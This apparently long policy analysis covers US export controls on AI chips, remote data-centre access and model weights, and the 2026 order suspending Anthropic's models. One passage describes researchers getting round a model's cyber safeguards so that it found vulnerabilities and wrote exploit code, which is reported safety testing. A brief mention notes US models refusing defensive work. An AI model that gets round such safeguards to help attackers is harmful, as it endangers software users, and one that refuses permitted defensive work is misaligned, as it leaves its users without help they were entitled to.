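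The Bureau of Industry and Security's position is fairly persuasive for a data centre built around one Chinese customer. But the Bureau's 2023 wording, "for an entity", contains no percentage, so an operator in 2024 would have struggled to work out that 51 per cent needed a licence and 49 per cent did not.

Several law firms contradict BIS's account of the earlier law. Legal 500's account, which relies on the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, concludes that the controls did not bar foreign data centres from offering remote access before this rule. Jones Day writes that the rule addresses a "gap". BIS's preamble calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which is consistent with its narrower claim about main users but also implies that the existing controls did not cover the rest.

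BIS says companies that violated the older requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Some operators therefore face an awkward choice before 17 February. An operator whose main customer is Chinese must apply for a licence to continue, and in applying it would have to tell BIS about a rental that BIS considers illegal. If it continues without telling BIS, it risks losing future supplies.

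Such an operator could cite the relief that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced in May for bona fide data centre operators. That would help explain why it kept serving the customer over the summer, but the relief covered only operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. A company that asked no questions about an obviously Chinese project would have a weaker defence than an ordinary cloud provider with hundreds of customers.

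### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of the EAR, lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that this authority covers everything in the new rule, because BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. These doubts apply more strongly to some parts of the rule than to others.

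BIS's legal authority is strongest over new shipments. Nvidia's sale of chips to the Thai operator is an export or reexport of an item, and BIS has long made such sales depend on what the buyer will do. Covering changes of use is also defensible, since the EAR define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use or end user. But the operator keeps the chips throughout, so a court would have to accept that renting out their computing power counts as a change in their end use.

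The 90-day requirement for existing services is the part most vulnerable to legal challenge. If the Thai operator was already serving the laboratory and continues to do so, no item moves and the service does not change on 19 November. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition in the EAR these licences would lift. BIS could answer that it is only announcing how it will treat the operator's future purchases, which it can already restrict. On that view, the requirement is a condition for doing business with American suppliers rather than a direct ban on the service.

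The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22, would remove much of this doubt. Congress has described the bill as expanding BIS's authority to restrict foreign adversaries' access to technologies "remotely through cloud computing services". BIS's support for the bill is some evidence that the agency lacked this power, but legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle a dispute over whether it already exists.

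The bill might also let BIS regulate Chinese customers of data centres in Texas, which the rule does not, because a power over remote access itself need not depend on the chips having left the country. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends, BIS will have to defend the rule under the 2018 Act. A court may not test the rule for some time, because that Act exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency's rules, and the question might first arise when an operator contests a penalty.

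## How far can export controls bind chip makers and suppliers in other countries?

BIS can regulate a data centre in Thailand because US law treats the chips inside it as subject to the EAR, even when a foreign company made them. Nvidia's AI chips come mainly from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. TSMC relies on machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The foreign suppliers' governments also license exports, but their controls cover less than the American ones.

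### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule has several versions for different goods and customers. Friling Law's *Semiconductor Export Controls In 2026* (2026) explains that each version applies only when a product meets two sets of criteria.

The foreign direct product rule applies two tests to products made outside the United States. The first concerns how the product was made. A chip meets this test if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory such as an etching machine, is itself a direct product of such technology. The second test concerns where the product is going, who will receive it or what they will use it for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes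 each version of the rule as covering a specific combination of items, destinations, end users or end uses.

Suppose the hypothetical Beijing laboratory designs its own AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 and orders it from TSMC. The chip meets the first part of the test even if the laboratory's engineers used only Chinese design software, because TSMC's factory depends on American machines. Using American design software may also be enough to meet it.

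The second part is now easy to meet for advanced AI chips. In October 2022, this version of the rule covered only chips going to China, but it now applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it repealed the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. The laboratory's chip is therefore subject to the EAR whether TSMC ships it to Beijing or Tokyo.

A shipment can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. TSMC needs a licence to send this chip to Beijing, but not to send a similar chip from an approved American designer to a Japanese customer. A simple washing machine controller might also meet the first part of the test, but no version of the rule covers shipping it to an ordinary Chinese buyer.

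The first part is hard to avoid at the frontier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) says it is extremely challenging to make chips above its performance limits without US technology, software and tools.

### American parts in foreign products

The de minimis rule is a separate test, based on what a product contains:

controlled US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made product

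A foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value. The limit is usually 25 per cent, but it falls to 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran. Only US content that would itself need a licence for the destination counts. If a Japanese company sells a $10 million machine to China with $2 million of such parts, the share is 20 per cent and this rule does not apply. If the machine contains $3 million of such parts, the share is 30 per cent and the rule applies.

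For some goods, BIS has set the limit at zero. In October 2023 it added certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, if they were going to advanced chip factories in China. A single controlled American part was then enough to give BIS jurisdiction over two older models from the Dutch company ASML. The zero limit does not apply if the exporting country has its own export controls on the machine, as the Netherlands has had since September 2024.

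A product with no American parts can still fall under the foreign direct product rule. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, including machines containing chips that can't be made without US technology, as almost all modern machines do. BIS exempted equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The exemption rewards governments that adopt their own controls.

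### The Entity List and companies owned by listed ones

An ordinary Entity List entry restricts only goods that are already subject to the EAR. For some companies, BIS adds a footnote that brings more foreign-made goods under its jurisdiction. It did this to Huawei in 2020 and, in 2023, to 13 Chinese companies involved in developing AI chips. In December 2024 it created another footnote, which restricts foreign-made equipment for certain Chinese chip factories.

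The list names companies individually, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that was not on it. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule adds listed companies' stakes together, so a Shenzhen equipment maker is covered if one listed company holds 30 per cent of it and another holds 20 per cent.

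BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks later. According to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025), this followed talks in which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS extended the suspension, the rule is in force again.

The suspension mattered more for chipmaking equipment than for advanced AI chips. The ultimate-parent test for chips already covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries, but many equipment controls depend on which factory is buying. An unlisted subsidiary could buy a machine that its listed parent could not, if no other control applied.

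### Checks on foundries and packagers

A foundry may not know what its customer's chip can do. The designer supplies the technical details, and contracts can stop the foundry from analysing the design files. A separate company often packages the finished silicon, a step that can include joining several pieces and adding memory.

The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that favours tighter controls on China, says that nearly three million pieces of silicon TSMC made for the Chinese designer Sophgo ended up with Huawei. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in AI processors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits.

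The January 2025 foundry rule therefore reversed the burden of proof by presuming that logic chips made with advanced processes, roughly those called 16 or 14 nanometres and below, are controlled data-centre chips. The foundry or packager needs a licence unless it overcomes the presumption in one of three ways. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the November 2026 rule narrowed these three ways.

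| Way to overcome the presumption | From January 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorised" | Available | Still available |
| A foundry packages the chip outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and verifies the transistor count | Available to any designer | Closed if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly controlled countries |
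| An approved packager verifies the transistor count | Available to any designer | Closed to the same designers |

BIS approves designers and packagers individually, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that BIS keeps no list of approved foundries. Authorised status is a temporary alternative to individual approval for designers that are headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate with US controls, have no Chinese parent, and agree to supply the foundry with information for BIS.

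The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives these companies until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. Authorised status then lasts 180 days from the application. A designer that applies on the last day would lose it on 29 June 2027, even if the bureau has not decided.

The transistor limit is normally 30 billion, with higher limits in some cases for chips without HBM. The House committee objects that a Chinese designer could stay below the limit and still get a chip that exceeds US performance thresholds. A rough calculation supports this. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A chip with 30 billion transistors that used them equally well would have:

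15,832 × 30 ÷ 80 ≈ 5,900 TPP

That is above the main threshold of 4,800, although a less efficient design would fall short. A chip above the threshold remains controlled even if the foundry's count overcomes the presumption, so this is a failure of detection rather than a coverage gap.

The November rule removes this option for designers whose Chinese ownership is known. It also requires a licence to send a controlled advanced chip anywhere if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. This should settle the doubt over whether foundries still had to make these checks after May 2025. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (the same committee under another name) had also raised that doubt with BIS. However, a front company in the Philippines that hid its Chinese parent could still try to use the transistor count.

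The new restrictions affect many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes, has about 19 billion transistors. Under the 2025 rule, such a chip could be cleared based on its transistor count, but TSMC would now apparently need a licence unless BIS approved Xiaomi as a designer.

The controls also affect friendly countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not approved, because they cannot qualify as authorised. Korean industry fears losing orders from smaller designers, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). Six of the 24 approved packagers, including Samsung, are Korean.

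### What allied governments control themselves

None of the four main allied producers has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Each controls exports from its own territory and some technology transfers.

ASML, based in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories use. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for the more advanced of ASML's immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are an older generation than EUV. It has since extended this requirement to older immersion models and some measuring equipment. Dutch officials decide case by case and do not use the American list of restricted Chinese factories. Many DUV machines still go to China. For chips themselves, the Netherlands mainly applies the EU's common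 list of dual-use goods.

Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition and etching. The rule does not name China, but exporters need individual licences for sales there, while simpler licences cover sales to about 40 friendly countries. Japan's chip controls draw largely on lists agreed between governments.

South Korea also relies largely on the international lists for chips and equipment. Companies there must notify the government or get its approval before transferring "national core technologies", such as advanced memory processes, abroad. This requirement protects Korean industry as well as national security. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, but the main restriction on their sales of it to China is BIS's December 2024 rule, not a Korean one.

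Taiwan requires permits to export strategic high-technology goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to its list of restricted customers. A year later, the government was considering much tougher limits on AI chip exports to China, according to *Taiwan reportedly weighs tougher AI chip export curbs* (Chen, 2026). The change would bring Taiwan's rules closer to US rules and help the government fight smuggling.

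All four governments can require a licence for spare parts, software or technical data on their control lists. None appears to have a general ban on repairing machines already in China. US law goes further by restricting Americans' support for advanced Chinese factories, even when the equipment is foreign, but it exempts some employees of American and allied companies.

Servicing matters because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML machines using second-hand components and outside engineers. The upgrades helped them make 7-nanometre AI chips without buying restricted machines. Tighter rules on ASML would not stop outside engineers from doing this work.

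### China's equipment purchases and the MATCH Act

The committee argues in its 2026 report that the gaps in equipment controls are larger than most people realise. China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from five major foreign equipment companies. Five Chinese customers already under US restrictions were among those companies' largest buyers between 2022 and 2024. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

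These sales were not necessarily evasion, since many important tools were restricted only for some Chinese chipmakers, according to the report. The controls alone also do not explain the increase, because ASML was filling old Chinese orders while demand from other customers was weak. Still, the increase shows how much equipment China could buy while governments negotiated and added restrictions in stages.

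The committee wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act (H.R. 8170), which would restrict exports of the most important chipmaking tools to all of China. The State and Commerce Departments would first ask allies to adopt matching restrictions. If they did not, the United States would close the remaining gaps itself through foreign direct product rules, limits on US content or end-use controls. The bill would also prohibit servicing equipment subject to the EAR in advanced Chinese chip factories. Like the AI bills, it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends.

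### Malaysia and Singapore

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced American AI chips, and companies must notify the government at least 30 days in advance. Malaysian officials can therefore stop a shipment to China, which American officials cannot do on Malaysian soil. The requirement does not apply to chips that stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses them remotely.

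In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. If a data centre had imported 10,000 chips but drew enough power for only 2,000, officials could ask it to explain where the rest were. But they could not tell from either figure who rents the chips. If Malaysia enforces the disclosure rule and shares the information, Malaysian buyers could find it easier to get chips under the new US licence requirement for Malaysia.

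Singapore enforces internationally agreed export controls, but its government told parliament in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral measures. It still expects companies in Singapore to respect foreign controls that apply to them, and does not want them to use the country to evade those controls through deception. Prosecutors have brought fraud charges against people suspected of lying to suppliers about where servers would go. These charges do not depend on US export law having force in Singapore. This approach would not reach an operator that openly rented chips to a Chinese customer.

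### Should the United States act alone?

The main advantages of unilateral rules are speed and leverage. BIS's October 2022 rules covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Japan's equipment controls followed after nine months and the Dutch controls after eleven months, and neither was as broad. The United States can also bind a company whose own government has not acted, if that company cannot operate without American technology.

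TSMC's response to the Huawei rule in 2020 is strong evidence of that leverage. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue the year before, yet TSMC stopped accepting its orders and ended shipments by September. The Sophgo case shows the limit of that leverage, because a foundry willing to comply can still fail to recognise the customer behind an order.

Allies have sometimes resisted such controls. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered companies to fulfil their contracts, and the United States withdrew the restrictions within months. European governments have been more tolerant of the chip controls. An EU law forbids the bloc's companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but the EU has not added the chip rules to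 that law.

Foreign companies can also remove American parts from their products. After the United States put commercial satellites under its stricter arms-export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space marketed satellites to Chinese customers as free of controlled US parts. The US government moved most commercial satellites back to the EAR in 2014, partly because American companies had been losing business.

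That strategy is easier under the de minimis rule, because a manufacturer may only need to replace a few components. TSMC would have to replace much of the equipment in its factories to escape the foreign direct product rule. The House committee finds that Chinese toolmakers still lag foreign leaders in most categories needed for frontier chips. Over time, however, US controls give both China and foreign suppliers a reason to develop alternatives.

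Retaliation is the most immediate danger. Ten days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, China announced that foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value could need a Chinese licence. The rule copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. A month later, both governments suspended their new rules. Other trade disputes also contributed to this deal, but the United States gave up a control, at least for a year, to protect its supply of materials.

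The legal objection is also serious. In the pipeline dispute, a court in The Hague ordered an American company's Dutch subsidiary to honour its contract despite the US restrictions. The court considered nationality, protection of the state and effects on US territory, and found that none gave the United States jurisdiction over the sale. That case does not settle whether the chip rules are lawful, since the American security argument may be stronger for military AI than it was for a pipeline. The United States can also cut off a company's future access to US technology without a foreign court's help.

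The evidence that unilateral rules work is stronger for chip production than for equipment servicing. BIS can threaten to cut TSMC off from machines and software it needs every day, but it would struggle to find an independent engineer repairing an old Dutch machine in Shanghai. The restrictions on EUV machines, which the committee considers a success, depended on the Dutch government refusing a licence after American diplomacy.

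The MATCH Act would use the threat of unilateral rules to speed up such diplomacy. Its effect would depend partly on whether allies believed Washington would carry out the threat and accept Chinese retaliation. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule gives them reason to doubt this.

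## Can export controls reach AI models as well as chips?

The United States has tried twice to apply export controls to AI models themselves. BIS wrote a general rule on model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two models from one company, Anthropic, and withdrew the restrictions after 18 days.

### Classification 4E091

Besides setting country tiers for chips, the AI Diffusion Rule created a category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The control applied to the weights, not to use of the model. An Indian company could have queried an American model over the internet without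 its supplier needing a licence, because the company would never have received the weights.

The rule exempted published weights, in line with the general principle that the EAR do not cover technology anyone can obtain. An American developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Delhi, but not to post them online. The Biden administration also said it would not restrict closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones, since a foreign buyer could download an equivalent.

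Models trained abroad could fall under the control too. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the foreign direct product rule to weights, treating the data centre as the factory and its chips as the factory's machines. If the hypothetical Beijing laboratory had trained a model above the threshold on H100s in Thailand, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights home. BIS would have struggled to enforce this, because weights can be sent electronically without passing through customs.

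The control would also have narrowed a gap that the November 2026 rule leaves open, the rental of chips inside the United States. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes a warning to American cloud providers about training an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handing over the weights. The Beijing laboratory could still have rented chips in Texas, but it would have needed a licence to send a closed model above the threshold to China.

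No one ever had to comply with the rule, because BIS dropped it two days before the compliance deadline. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that the November 2026 rule removed. The US now has no export control written specifically for model weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* puts the number of partners at about 50 organisations.

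Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The department can send one without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic required a licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes it. It therefore covered an American customer working in Paris as well as a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

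In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in the United States. But the order took effect immediately, and *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn, reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

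Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no special ability. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

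Just Security reports that some observers suspected the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, which is some evidence against this explanation. But that was only a request, and Anthropic's order was backed by the threat of criminal penalties.

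### Is answering a foreigner's question an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia and certain other countries.

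Mayer Brown doubts that either legal ground supports an order this broad. The Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, which the letter did not identify. A user who asks a model a question over the internet receives an answer, not weights or source code, and BIS had advised since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order also covered users in Britain and Japan.

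Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, sets out their letter.

Commerce could answer that interim controls exist for cases too urgent for that process. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis in the models' reported offensive abilities. That is a good argument for restricting users in China and Russia. To justify a worldwide restriction, Commerce would also have to argue that a Chinese agency could easily open an account in Canada. That is plausible, but the same argument would justify restricting almost any online service.

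An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order while the suit was pending, so the government's claim that it can control access to a model remains largely untested.

Critics called the order licensing by another name, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up voluntary government reviews of new models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. The critics have a point about the effect, because although the letter formally concerned exports, in practice Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 to anyone until Commerce agreed. Anthropic's October draft bill would require the department to get a court order before doing this again.

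### Why Commerce withdrew the order

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. DW reports that Lutnick's letter cited the company's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

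The withdrawal was therefore part of a bargain, and Commerce did not concede that its original concern was mistaken. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the department's own testing body, judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical case in June was weak.

The bargain did not create a general rule. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI, at the White House's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. Such a request legally binds no one, so a foreign developer or a less cooperative American one could ignore it.

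### How allies and customers reacted

Within two days, the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not learn from the episode and diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

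France's prime minister announced on 16 June that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from the French developer Mistral, and he cited the loss of access to Anthropic's models as a reason. Bergen and Nussbaum also report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that the Canadian developer Cohere had a "huge" number of enquiries. This is stronger evidence of alarm than of customers switching. France is unlikely to have chosen and prepared a national tool in four days, and the enquiries to Cohere may not lead to contracts.

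*The Anthropic episode*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, disputes the idea that Washington had used a "kill switch" against Europe. It argues that the government wanted to address a safety problem and that export control, which by its nature applies to foreigners, was probably the only legal tool available. Americans also lost access. This argument is persuasive for the first two weeks but less so afterwards, because Mythos 5 returned first to organisations in the United States. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models.

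*Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, published by The Decoder, reports that European researchers drew opposite lessons. Some want large joint investments in European AI, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) describes an EU action plan of 7 July, which acknowledged that companies outside the Union develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who can use them.

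In a letter published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), five US senators warned that customers who cannot predict their access to American models will turn to Chinese ones. They noted that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List roughly doubled after the suspension. Investors evidently expected the laboratory to benefit, though its share price does not measure how many customers switched.

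### Companies' own rules on nationality and ownership

Since 30 June, American developers have again decided for themselves which foreign customers to accept. Anthropic has the strictest known policy. In September 2025 it barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, including China. The policy resembles the headquarters test that BIS applies to chips, except that Anthropic enforces it through its terms of service and can change it at will.

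The Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese technology groups Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) summarises the report and the companies' positions.

| Company | Hong Kong | Chinese-owned customers in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
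| Anthropic | Restricted | Barred if more than half Chinese-owned |
| OpenAI | Restricted | Some accepted, where OpenAI believes it can enforce its protections |
| Google | Accepted | Accepted, under terms that ban training rival models on its answers |

All three parent groups are on a Pentagon list of companies with suspected links to the Chinese military, but that list restricts what the Defense Department buys and does not stop OpenAI from selling to a subsidiary in Singapore. So the hypothetical Beijing laboratory's Singapore subsidiary could need a licence to buy 100 H100s but none to use an American model far better than anything it could train on them. The government has left companies to decide whether to sell this access, and since no current export rule is meant to restrict it, it is not a coverage gap in the strict sense.

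Voluntary policies can work faster than regulations. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users in mid-2026 because it suspected them of copying its models' abilities. But a company that refuses Chinese-owned customers gives up revenue that a competitor may collect. Ownership can also be hard to trace. The Atlantic Council compares the problem to the spyware trade, in which vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries to escape export controls. It wants resellers and large customers to disclose who ultimately owns them.

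### Weights that nobody can recall

Weights are far easier to move across a border than chips, as the size of the file shows:

file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in a little over two hours.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an export licence can no longer control who gets them. Officials could act only before publication, by requiring developers to get permission. That would amount to licensing AI development, and it would bind an American developer but not Moonshot or Z.ai. Controls on unpublished weights could still deter a company from selling them abroad. Thieves would ignore those controls, so laboratory security matters more for preventing theft.

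### Distillation

Even when a model's weights are secret, another developer can copy some of its abilities by training a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Developers often distill their own models legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over rivals who do it without permission.

In a letter to a Senate committee in 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, the Atlantic Council reports. That is an average of about 1,160 exchanges per account. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, an assumption made only for scale, they would total:

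29 million × 1,000 = 29 billion tokens

This is about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. The effect could still be large, because a developer can choose answers that teach the skills its own model lacks, such as programming. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of the benefit. Anthropic's figures cover only how much it alleges Alibaba took, and do not establish how much Alibaba's models improved or how far distillation explains why the Chinese lag is short.

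Export controls are badly suited to preventing distillation. American developers sell their models' answers, and a buyer in Singapore can pass them to Beijing as text. The June order would have stopped foreigners from distilling Fable 5 lawfully, but only by denying the model to every foreigner, and someone using a false American identity might still have gained access. Identity checks and limits on suspicious accounts are more precise. They make distillation harder but not impossible, since a determined customer can spread its requests over many accounts.

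The US government has also considered punishing those who benefit from distillation. A White House memorandum of April 2026 called distillation of American models a national security concern, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation that could lead to sanctions. Sanctions might deter a Chinese company that needs foreign banks or customers, but they would not remove the distilled abilities from a model it had already trained or from copies of weights it had already published.

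### Restricting Chinese models where people use them

American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights, so some legislators want to restrict their use in the United States. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader bill in January 2025 that would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics said it could make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime.

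The Commerce Department might be able to act without a new law. It can already prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Model weights that anyone can download free would be harder to restrict, because the statute behind this power exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on the Chinese app TikTok.

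Supporters of restrictions cite the risks listed in the five senators' letter, including censorship, espionage and theft of intellectual property. The espionage argument is strongest for services that a Chinese company hosts, because users send it their data. An American hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own isolated servers sends nothing to China. But a developer can train censorship into the weights themselves, and could also train in hidden flaws that are difficult to detect. A ban would also reduce the commercial reward for distillation, at least in the American market.

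Opponents can reply that a ban would mainly restrict people who obey the law, since a criminal who wants a model with weak safeguards can download one anyway, and a ban in the United States would not affect users in Jakarta or São Paulo. Officials would also have to decide when a modified model stops being Chinese, because American companies build products on modified versions of Chinese weights. Defenders could lose a useful tool. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model in July because, according to the senators, American models kept refusing the work.

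A ban on federal use is easier to defend than a general one. The government can check what its own agencies install, and it has sensitive data to protect. A general ban would require officials to police private computers for files that are easy to copy and rename, and it would be unlikely to keep those files from the people most likely to misuse them.

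## How have Chinese developers moved their computing and companies in response to controls?

Chinese developers have responded to American chip controls mainly by renting computing power abroad while keeping their headquarters and staff in China. Some may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Few have moved the whole company, and after the start-up Manus did, Beijing tried to undo its sale to an American buyer.

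### How much computing do Chinese companies rent abroad?

The Institute for Progress, which wants tighter controls, published the most widely quoted estimate of China's AI computing in October 2026. The institute counts Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing rented from foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, and measures them all in H100-equivalents. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports that the institute expected rented computing to supply about 24 per cent of the total by the end of 2026 and smuggled chips about 22 per cent. The institute expected the rented share to reach 31 per cent a year later, and placed about three-quarters of the rented computing in South-East Asia.

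In absolute terms, rentals would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, while China's total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. Rentals would therefore provide a large part of the growth:

(2.8 − 1.0) ÷ (8.8 − 4.6) ≈ 43%

This forecast assumed that the trends before the November 2026 rule would continue, so it is a guide to what the rule might prevent.

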